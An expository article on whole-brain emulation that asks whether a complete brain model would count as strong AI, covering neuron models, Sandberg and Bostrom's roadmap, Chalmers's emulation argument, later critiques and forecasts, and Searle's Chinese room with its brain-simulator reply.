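# Whole-brain emulation and whether a complete brain model would be strong AI

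## What a brain emulation is and what "strong AI" means

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's inner workings closely enough to behave as that brain does, and for the same internal reasons. The usual proposal, popularly called "uploading", is to scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software and run it on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain, but philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers have argued about the result, partly because it seems to offer a route to human-level AI without anyone having to understand how intelligence works.

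"Strong AI" can mean either a machine with the general intelligence of a person or a machine that has a mind. Whether a complete brain model would be strong AI, and whether an incomplete one could be a partial AI, depends on which meaning is used. Somebody might accept that a perfect copy of an accountant's brain could do the accounts, but still doubt that the copy understood them or felt anything.

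### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The older meaning of "strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle, who contrasted it with "weak" AI in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). On the weak view, a computer is a tool for studying the mind that helps researchers state hypotheses precisely and test them. On the strong view, a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, so the program explains how people understand things too. Searle attacked the strong view, chiefly with the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules to answer questions in a language he cannot read. He denied only that running a program could ever be enough by itself for thought, which is a narrower claim than readers often suppose. He held that machines can think, since human beings are biological machines, and he allowed that engineers might one day build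 a thinking machine, perhaps with a different chemistry.

Later writers used "strong AI" in a different sense. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described it as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. He contrasted it with "narrow" AI, which, in a passage quoted by the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks. He estimated that a functional equivalent of all the brain's regions would need about 10 quadrillion calculations a second. He expected the algorithms to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and effective models of most of it to exist within two decades. Biological research has moved more slowly. Twenty years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, still placed comprehensive emulation of mouse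 and human brains at the proof-of-concept stage.

Most researchers now call this second meaning artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 paper, and to Shane Legg, who came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Goertzel preferred it to "strong AI" because it avoided Searle's definition, according to Proulx's (2007) summary of one of Goertzel's papers. The two terms have never been fully separate. A survey, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), describes AGI as fundamentally different from strong AI, yet lists a degree of self-awareness among the features of AGI systems.

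Researchers have also tried to measure strong AI in the ability sense. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people to score ten abilities, worth ten points each, and counts 100% as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories. That total is out of date, but the memory score is relevant to brain models because a copy of a brain would presumably also score zero if the copy's connections could not change.

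Burnell and colleagues use a different list of ten faculties, including perception, learning and social cognition, and compare a system with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They state that their scheme concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. They treat a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. A perfect copy of an ordinary person would usually have at least one such weakness, because few people reach the median on all ten faculties. If the ten scores were independent, about one person in a thousand would, but real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the true share is larger. Even an accurate copy of a person could therefore fall short of a published AGI threshold.

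A system could be strong AI in one sense and not in the other. Searle said that his desk adding machine calculates but understands nothing, and he thought the same could be true of a machine that answered questions as well as any native speaker of Chinese. If he was right, a computer could in principle pass every test that Hendrycks or Burnell might set it and have no mind. An animal such as a dog can have a mind without human-level ability. Searle found it natural to credit dogs and apes with mental states, because their behaviour makes little sense otherwise and because their bodies are so like ours. If Searle was wrong and running the right program is enough for a mind, a faithful emulation of a dog's brain would be strong AI in his sense, though it would fail nearly every item on a test for educated adults.

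It is less certain whether general intelligence and consciousness can occur separately in practice. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, finds that many features that theorists treat as signs of consciousness resemble those a system would need for general intelligence. Machines might therefore become stronger candidates for consciousness as they become more capable. But the link may hold only in living things, in which case people will attribute feelings to intelligent machines that have none. The problem is more acute for an emulation because its design comes from the brain, the one kind of system in which everyone agrees that intelligence and consciousness occur together.

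### Neurons, spikes and connectomes

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's fast signals. Each keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other cells push this voltage up or down, and when it passes a threshold, the neuron fires an electrical pulse called a spike. The spike lasts about a thousandth of a second and runs along the axon, the cell's output fibre. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the next cell. Some synapses have a much larger effect than others, and many grow stronger or weaker with use, which is a large part of how animals learn.

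A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice with software and a lot of human proofreading. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy captures very little about molecules. The map mostly omits which chemicals a neuron releases, which receptors are on the other side of the synapse, and which ion channels (pores in the membrane) determine how readily the cell fires.

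To make a connectome run, a modeller has to add equations for the neurons. The commonest choice for large models is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the whole cell as a single point without branches:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, V_rest is the voltage it settles to without input, I is the input current, and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, and R I is the effect of the input current. The equation doesn't produce spikes itself, so the modeller adds a rule that records a spike and resets V to V_rest whenever V reaches the threshold.

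Suppose a neuron has a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50 millivolts, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a resistance of 10 megohms. A steady current of 2.5 nanoamps, multiplied by the resistance, gives 25 millivolts, so the voltage rises toward −45 millivolts. It rises by about 25/20, or 1.25 millivolts, in the first millisecond and slightly less in the next, because current has begun to leak out. It crosses the threshold after 20 × ln(25/5), or about 32 milliseconds, then resets and repeats the cycle about 31 times a second. With 1.5 nanoamps, the voltage levels off at −55 millivolts and the neuron never fires. With 5 nanoamps, it fires about 98 times a second, roughly three times as often as with 2.5 nanoamps.

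A network model consists of many copies of this equation, with each spike adding to or subtracting from the input of the neurons downstream. Such a model takes little computing power to run, but it leaves out a good deal, such as the branches of real neurons, which process signals before they reach the cell body. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments or, like the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, track the ion channels whose opening and closing produces the spike. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, how much of this detail a faithful copy needs is a central unresolved question of the field.

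### Simulation and emulation

In ordinary speech, "simulation" and "emulation" are interchangeable. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguished them in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the technology, and Zanichelli and colleagues follow that usage. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the processes that led to them. An emulation matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail.

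Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Let x(t) be the internal state of the original system at time t. A rule f determines the next state from the input and the current state, x(t+1) = f(input, x(t)), and a second rule g determines the output from the state. A model with its own state X and update rule F simulates the original if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

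A printed table of spike times for each input current would simulate the model neuron above, while a program that steps V through the equation emulates it, even if the program stores V in different units. Whether that program also emulates the living cell depends on the level of detail at which one compares them, so a claim of emulation is incomplete unless the level is specified. The program may emulate the cell well enough at the level of input currents and spike times, but it does not emulate the cell's ion channels.

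Chaos is a problem for the strict definition. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a brain and its copy would diverge however good the copy was. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard. Brains work despite being noisy, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would be practically indistinguishable from one of the courses the original brain might have taken. A successful emulation of a person would then behave in character, but it could not be used to predict what that person will say next week.

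Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and may imitate the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make up something plausible, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with an emulation, which would contain the trace that the event left in the brain and could retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An emulation might also invent a memory, since people invent childhood memories in good faith and a faithful emulation would do so where its original would have. The language model would still differ from the emulation, because it has no access to the unrecorded memory,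 however well it has learned the diary.

Two further definitions make success harder to claim. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. They also propose a "minimal brain emulation", which sets out the properties a model must have to count as an emulation, based on criteria such as the accuracy of its wiring, the variety of its cell types and its capacity to change with experience. A model that meets this minimum is a candidate, and its accuracy must still be measured separately.

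None of these definitions mentions a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom use "mind emulation" for a brain model that produces the felt effects of a mind, and "person emulation" for one that reproduces a particular person's mind. They leave open whether any brain model would qualify as either. Philosophers tend to use "simulation" for any computer model of a process. When Searle says that a simulation of understanding does not understand, he means to include models that the engineers would call emulations.

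### What a mind might depend on

Much of the hope that an emulation would have a mind rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever material is involved. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, uses belief to explain the attraction of this view. Perception gives rise to beliefs, beliefs combine with desires to produce action, and people reason from one belief to another. A state that did none of this would hardly count as a belief.

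If the causal role is what matters, different materials could fill it. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. On this view, creatures with silicon "brains" could have beliefs as real as ours. An emulation is meant to be a functional isomorph of its original, a system whose parts interact in the same causal pattern as the original's at a stated level of detail. For a functionalist, an isomorph at the right level of detail has the same mental states as the brain it copies.

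"Having a mind" can mean at least two things here, intentionality and phenomenal consciousness, and functionalism may suit the first better than the second. A mental state has intentionality if it is about something. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, whereas a vague, undirected anxiety is about nothing in particular. (The term has no special connection with intending to do things.) Searle made intentionality the test of understanding and denied that a program could supply it. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee. A kettle presumably has none. Mandelbaum finds the functional account plausible for beliefs but much shakier for experiences such as seeing green. It is easy to say what a belief does, but far harder to explain the look of green entirely in terms of what it does. One could therefore consistently hold that an emulation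 would believe it was looking at a lawn but have no experience of the colour.

### Three questions for any brain model

In the ability sense, whether a brain model is strong AI depends on what it can do. Tests can largely settle this, provided that the model can receive questions and give answers.

Performance tests do not settle whether a brain emulation would understand or feel anything, because people who agree on everything a machine does may still disagree about whether it has a mind. The answer depends on which mental states, if any, functionalism is true of, so understanding and feeling may need separate answers.

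A brain model is partial if it lacks whole regions of the brain, lacks processes such as learning, or represents neurons too coarsely to behave like the original. The 90% rule counts only neurons, so a model that has every neuron but whose synapses never change is "whole brain" by that rule, even though it is still partial.

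## The 2008 roadmap's full emulation, and whether it would count as general AI

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in brain scanning, computing, neurobiology and nanotechnology discussed how one might copy a human brain. They deferred questions of consciousness and personal identity and focused on engineering, asking what one would have to measure, how large a computer the copy would need, and which techniques were still missing. Any argument that emulation leads to general AI depends on the answers to these questions.

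### Scan, interpret, simulate

The first step is to scan the brain by slicing and imaging it, the same method used to produce a connectome. Sandberg and Bostrom chose this destructive method because they thought a living brain would be hard to scan in enough detail. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and workshop participants agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Compressed images of a whole human brain at a slightly finer resolution would fill about a billion terabytes.

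Interpretation turns the images into a database of parts. Software has to trace the cells, correct distortions, find the synapses, sort the cells into types and estimate the parameters in the equations. For an integrate-and-fire neuron, these include the threshold, the time constant, the resistance and the strength of every synapse. An electron microscope shows none of them directly, so the software has to infer them from visible features such as the size and shape of the parts.

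In the simulation, a computer applies the equations to every part of the brain model, step after step, while other programs simulate a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a fairly crude body would be enough at first, although a newly started emulation might need time to learn to use it. Even a convincing environment for all the senses would take only several hundred trillion operations a second, a tiny fraction of what the brain model would need.

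The plan is attractive because it requires so little understanding of the brain. Researchers have to find out how a piece of cortex is wired and how its parts respond to signals, but not why it is arranged that way. Similarly, a programmer who reproduces the processor of an old games console can run every game written for it without knowing how any of them works. If rhythmic firing across the cortex is important for thought, and the rhythm arises from the properties of single neurons and their connections, then a correct copy of those neurons and connections will produce it even if nobody knew it mattered.

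Emulating a brain is harder than the comparison with a console suggests, because the engineers who designed the console's processor documented what each instruction does, and nobody has a comparable manual for the neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation needs a great deal of low-level understanding. They think it also needs some high-level understanding, because otherwise nobody could tell which data to collect or whether an emulation was working.

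By 2025 this difficulty had changed the plan. Zanichelli and colleagues gave recordings from living brains the same importance as scanning and modelling, because a wiring diagram leaves many of a model's parameters undetermined. Recordings narrow the range of possible values by showing how often neurons fire and how they respond when an experimenter stimulates or silences their neighbours. But recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will probably remain extremely difficult for a long time. The proposed alternative is to learn how function depends on structure in worms, fish larvae and flies, where researchers can hope to measure both, and then apply the results to scans of larger brains. Nobody knows whether relationships found in these animals would hold in human cortex.

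### How much detail the copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the possible models into eleven levels, from the high-level modules of classic AI down to quantum interactions between molecules. The table shows six of them. Its last column gives their two estimates of when a million dollars would buy enough processing power for a human brain, one extrapolated from supercomputers and a more cautious one from ordinary computers.

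| Level | What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 / 2023 |
| 4 | Spikes of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 / 2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 / 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 / 2087 |
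| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048 / 2093 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 / 2201 |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the necessary level between 4 and 6. Two hoped a simpler model would be enough, and two suspected that at least the first emulations might need levels 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes.

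The processing figure for level 4 is easy to check. The roadmap assumes 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections, so each neuron has about 10^4. Updating a connection takes 10 arithmetic operations, and the model does this 1,000 times a second, or about once in the time that a spike lasts:

10^11 neurons × 10^4 connections × 10 operations × 10^3 updates per second = 10^19 operations per second

The roadmap's table gives 10^18, which is ten times too low under the roadmap's own assumptions. The storage figure is right, because 10^15 connections at 8 bytes each come to 8,000 terabytes.

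The web page for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirements for a human-scale simulation at about 10^19 operations a second, the same as the corrected figure, and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. The match is partly luck. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) allows 1 million to 10 million operations a second for each neuron and its synapses, which works out to roughly 10^17 to 10^18 for 86 billion neurons.

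Correcting the tenfold error moves Sandberg and Bostrom's dates for level 4 only from 2019 and 2042 to about 2023 and 2048, because they estimated that the processing a dollar buys grows tenfold roughly every four to six years. Choosing the wrong level is much more serious. If spikes and synapses are not enough and the model has to track ion channels, it needs a thousand times the corrected figure.

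The right level of detail depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A physicist can simulate a laser's light accurately without modeling individual atoms, because the light as a whole follows its own equations. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones is inaccurate. The brain could resemble either. Experimenters have shown that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small causes sometimes have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no suitable cut-off between the atomic and the large scale.

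### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom also divide success into grades. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them, none of which is an emulation. At the next grade, a running model produces recognisable brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of one person's memories and skills, and its activity resembles that person's brain activity more than anyone else's. They define three further grades but do not pursue them: filling a human social role such as a job, having conscious experience, and continuing the original person's identity.

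A species-generic emulation would be enough for general AI in the ability sense, provided that somebody then raised it like a child. An adult's knowledge is stored largely in the strengths of particular synapses, so an emulation that didn't copy a particular person's synapses would presumably start out knowing about as much as a newborn. To do an accountant's job on its first day, an emulation would have to copy an accountant's brain.

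Zanichelli and colleagues grade how a model is built as well as how it behaves. Their connectivity scale runs from random wiring, through statistical rules, to a complete connectome with verified synapses. Their scale for plasticity, a model's capacity to change with experience, runs from none to the full growth and pruning of connections. Its middle grades include short-term changes and rules such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, under which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to which of its two neurons fired first. The neuromodulation scale runs from no modulators to one, such as dopamine, then several, and finally whole systems of modulators that influence one another.

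Zanichelli and colleagues' web page lists minimum requirements for a brain emulation that fall well short of the top of these scales. The emulation must include approximately all the neurons, an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, diverse cell types, neurons at least as detailed as point neurons, and time steps short enough for spikes. It does not need plasticity or neuromodulation, so a model of a person could qualify without being able to learn a new name. Schons's stricter working definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation adds the growth and pruning of connections, neurons divided into compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. To count as general AI, an emulation needs at least the plasticity.

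The web page also raises the threshold for "whole brain" from 90% of the neurons to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The change matters for humans because their neurons are unevenly distributed. Only about 16 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebral cortex, and most of the others are in the cerebellum. A model could leave out half the cortex and still pass the 90% rule, but it would fail the new rule on both neuron count and volume.

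### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the hope of reaching AI by copying a brain into an argument with three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI within centuries, unless something prevents people from using their capacity to build it, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

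Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ appears to fit that description, and he sees no good reason to think the brain is an exception. One could object that a nonphysical mind changes what the neurons do. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, the view that experience is not physical, but he finds little evidence for this kind of interference, and little reason to think that a model could not reproduce its effects if it did occur. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled, but the claim that the brain is a machine is the safest of the three premises.

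Premise 2 is the weak one. Chalmers supports it partly with the claim that a computer can simulate physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as anyone likes. At most, this shows that emulation is possible in principle. A model of every molecule would need 10^43 operations a second, and Sandberg and Bostrom's trend lines reach that in 2111 at the earliest, assuming computing keeps getting cheaper at the same pace for a century. Someone would also have to measure every molecule's starting position. The premise is plausible only if a much coarser model is enough, which depends on scale separation, and only if scans and recordings can supply the numbers it needs. Chalmers's other support, the steady growth of knowledge about biological machines, is more relevant, and "within centuries" allows plenty of time for that knowledge to grow.

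Premise 3 is nearly true by definition. Chalmers defines an emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can set aside the objection that the copy might understand nothing. But his definition leaves open how closely the behaviour must match. A model that reproduced human sleeping and waking but could not follow a conversation would replicate some human behaviour without being AI in his sense. The premise holds for an accurate copy of a reasonably able adult, or for a generic emulation that has grown up.

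The argument is valid, and its conclusion is about as secure as premise 2. The conclusion also covers only human-level AI. Chalmers points out that making an already accurate emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Researchers who wanted a more intelligent system would have to alter the emulated brain, or run many copies together on faster machines and hope that this is enough. He contrasts this with machine learning, where researchers can usually build a better system by improving the learning method.

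### An average adult by the AGI yardsticks

An exact copy of an adult of average ability, with its learning intact and a screen and keyboard to work with, would be AI by Chalmers's definition, since it would be as intelligent as an average human. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) describes the aim of AGI as one system that can do most or all of the tasks of narrow AI in a coordinated way, and so be fully as intelligent as a human. He adds that people differ, and that an AGI only has to fall somewhere within their range, as the copy would. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also counts an emulated person as AGI, with the qualification "in a sense".

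The same copy would probably still fall short of the stricter standards of Hendrycks, Burnell and their colleagues. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 also prove new theorems and write large programs, which the average adult cannot do. A ranking by mathematics and coding would therefore place the copy far below programs that many people still hesitate to call general.

A test of general intelligence is flawed if an ordinary person fails it. If a perfect copy of an average adult lacks general intelligence, then so does the adult, and the term no longer describes what people had in mind when they asked whether machines could have it. The problem is that the published thresholds combine breadth with level. A person who never learned calculus scores low in mathematics, but can read a recipe, calm a child, notice that a colleague is lying and learn a new job in a few months. A machine with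 the same mathematics score might have no other abilities.

Hendrycks and Burnell could reply that they designed their tests to find the gaps in machines, and that a strict threshold suits this purpose. A person can usually learn a missing skill, but a machine may lack the underlying ability altogether. This is a reasonable defence of the tests as diagnostic tools, but it implies that the average adult is general largely because of the capacity to learn, which a test of current skills measures badly. That is why it matters so much that the minimal definition of an emulation omits plasticity. A copy with fixed synapses would keep the accountant's knowledge of tax law up to the day of the scan, but it would lose the ability to learn, which had compensated for everything the accountant didn't know.

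Sandberg and Bostrom describe a more practical test, social role-fit, which an emulation passes if it can do everything that some normally human job requires. A copy of an ordinary person would pass for at least that person's own job. An emulation might run faster or slower than its original, which complicates the comparison a little. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so on his view a copy running at a hundred times normal speed would finish its work sooner but would be no more intelligent.

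### Is a copied human artificial?

Some people would call the copy human intelligence running on a computer, because nobody designed it and its abilities come from evolution and the life of the original person. Chalmers, discussing brains with electronic implants, stipulates that a system is artificial if some of the parts it thinks with are not biological, where "biological" means roughly "made of DNA-based material". By that test, an emulation is entirely artificial.

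The stipulation settles how to use the word, but the objection has a point, because engineers can make a thing without having designed it. If AI is a project to produce capable machines, an emulation succeeds. According to a paraphrase reported by Rapaport, John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, once said that he cared about intelligence and not about biology, and someone with those priorities need not mind how the machine was made. Rapaport himself takes AI to be an inquiry into how much of cognition is computable. A working emulation would answer that question by showing that a computer can produce the whole range of human behaviour. It would not explain how, because its builders could have copied every part without learning what any of them was for.

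### Might thought be uncomputable?

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brain activity is computable, or at least that any uncomputable part of it makes no difference to behaviour. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose denied that a computer could match the human mind. Both drew on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, which no machine following those rules can do. Penrose suggested that this ability comes from quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a computer can reach that conclusion too.

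Chalmers instead argues that because Penrose still regards the brain as a physical mechanism, engineers could in principle build an artificial system that exploits the same quantum processes. This defends the possibility of AI in general, but if Penrose is right, an emulation on an ordinary computer will still fail, however good the scan is.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that building accurate brain models would itself test the assumption that the brain's processes are computable, because if it were false, researchers should find major discrepancies between the models and real brains. Nobody has found a discrepancy that points to uncomputable processes, but existing models have so many ordinary faults that one would be hard to recognise. Mathematics has also become an unlikely place to find evidence that human thought is uncomputable, since computers running ordinary algorithms are now better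 at mathematics than almost everybody.

### Is the brain too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that the brain is too complex to emulate. As Rapaport summarizes their argument, human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. They argue that no such model is possible, because the brain is a complex system and any approximation of a complex system will deviate from reality exponentially. They conclude that AGI is impossible, as is anything more intelligent.

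Rapaport objects that they claim a logical impossibility but support it with evidence of practical difficulty. They compare their result to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, but their argument does not derive a contradiction as that proof does. They show that currently known mathematics cannot predict complex systems exactly, and they rely on the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that no future mathematics will do better. Rapaport also points out that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

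His other reply is that general intelligence does not need a perfect emulation, or any emulation. People drive, converse and plan using partial and inaccurate models of the world, and a machine could do the same. A self-driving car, for example, needs to be about as safe as a human driver, not provably safe. The AI systems of 2026 support this reply, since they are highly capable in many fields and were built without copying a brain. But defending AGI this way means giving up the claim that emulation is the way to achieve it. Anyone defending emulation still has to answer Landgrebe and Smith's argument directly.

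An emulation need not predict what its original will do next. Suppose a copy starts with an error of one part in a million, and chaos in the network doubles the error every tenth of a second. After 20 doublings, or two seconds, the error is as large as the signal. Measuring the brain a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only ten doublings, or one second. These figures are invented, but errors grow this way in any chaotic system. This is why a weather model cannot predict whether it will rain in Oxford on a particular afternoon next month, even though it produces realistic English weather.

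The original brain could not meet the standard either. If a person could live the same morning twice, with slightly different random noise in the neurons each time, the two mornings would also diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a weaker standard, under which the copy only has to behave in character. A researcher could check this by giving the person and the copy the same task a hundred times and comparing how much their answers, mistakes and reaction times vary. The copy passes if it differs from the person no more than the person differs from one occasion to the next.

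Another reason for Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism is that the behaviour of a complex system depends on more than the last step or two of its history. This is true of people, who may act on old grudges, for example. An emulation can account for this because the past affects a brain through the traces it left there. If a model's current state includes those traces, the model can calculate the next state without a record of how they formed.

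Their argument is stronger where it overlaps with a worry that Sandberg and Bostrom share. Both pairs use turbulence as an example of a system that resists modelling. If the brain is like turbulence in that events at the smallest scale keep altering the general character of its activity, and not just the details, then no practical model will behave as the brain does. Experiments will have to decide whether it is. The obvious one, which Sandberg and Bostrom recommend, is to emulate small pieces of nervous system at several levels of detail and see at what point adding detail stops improving the behaviour.

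### When a human emulation might arrive

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if models at the level of ion channels are enough, and that emulations of simple mammals should be possible one or two decades earlier. That was mainly a forecast about computers. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a different obstacle, a shortage of good experimental data. Faster chips do not remove that shortage, so computing trends can give the earliest date for an emulation but provide little evidence about the likely date.

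The cost of mapping the brain's wiring, or connectome, shows how far off full emulation is. Schons puts the current cost of tracing a mouse neuron at more than $1,000. At that price, a human connectome would cost at least $86 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that the cost will fall to about a dollar a neuron by 2030, a thousandfold reduction in about five years. It budgets $100 billion for the human brain, roughly what 86 billion neurons would cost at that price.

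Some of that reduction is plausible because so much of the cost has been human labour. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping the mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and having people check the traced neurons for mistakes would add $7 billion to $21 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, AI methods have since cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging. Recording living brains is harder to speed up. Schons thinks that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if at all.

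Researchers in the field remain fairly hopeful. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article for the Allen Institute, Muir (2026) reports that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years and that human emulation might happen in our lifetime. The article features Anton Arkhipov, who also co-wrote the 2025 survey, so it is hardly independent of it. "In our lifetime" is also a loose forecast, compatible with the roadmap's mid-century date and with one several decades later.

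Emulation could still come before other general AI, but only in unusual circumstances. This could happen if the test for generality requires something that other AI systems lack for decades, or if governments or companies halt the development of those systems while neuroscience continues. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers whether emulations could arrive in time to make that transition safer, for instance by providing more human thinking that people can trust. Given the forecasts above, they would have to arrive much sooner than most of the field expects. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

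Advanced AI is more likely to come before the first human emulation and help build it. Software already traces most of the neurons in a connectome, and better software might also learn to infer what a neuron does from how it looks. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI because it had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation despite lacking such a measure, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that emulation researchers still have no standard way to evaluate their models.

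## A brain simulated with water pipes: Searle's case against understanding by simulation

In 1980, Searle considered a computer that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain accurately enough to answer any question as she would. He granted that it would answer perfectly, but he denied that it would understand a word it read or wrote. His argument begins with a man in a locked room following a much simpler program.

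### The Chinese room

Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, even without being told. Schank's programs could answer such questions because they contained an outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

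Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's work himself in a locked room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and passing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are a restaurant outline, a story and some questions, or that he is passing back answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the rules are so good, that his answers look like a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either. He said that he partly understood German, but that the computer's understanding was zero.

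Someone who believes in emulation can accept all of this. A program with a hand-written outline of restaurant visits has very little in common with a brain, so its failure to understand would be no surprise. Searle's argument counts against emulation only if it also works for a program that copies a brain.

### From synapses to water pipes

Searle heard this objection at Berkeley and MIT and called it the brain simulator reply. Suppose the program contains no information about restaurants but simulates the sequence of neuron firings at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. It can run many processes in parallel, as her brain does. If the program matches her brain at every synapse, how could she understand the story if the machine doesn't?

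Searle first remarked that this was an odd reply for a supporter of strong AI to make. Strong AI had been attractive because it held that the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware, so one could explain the mind without studying neurons. Anyone who has to copy a brain to get a mind has given up that idea. This is a fair criticism of the AI of 1980, but it does not apply to whole-brain emulation, whose advocates always meant to copy the neurons.

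Searle's main answer was to have the man in the room operate an elaborate set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in his English rule book which valves to open and close. Once he has made all the right "firings", the Chinese answer comes out at the far end of the pipes. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle took it as obvious that the pipes don't either. To the objection that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle replied that the man could in principle memorise the whole network and carry out the firings in his imagination, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant.

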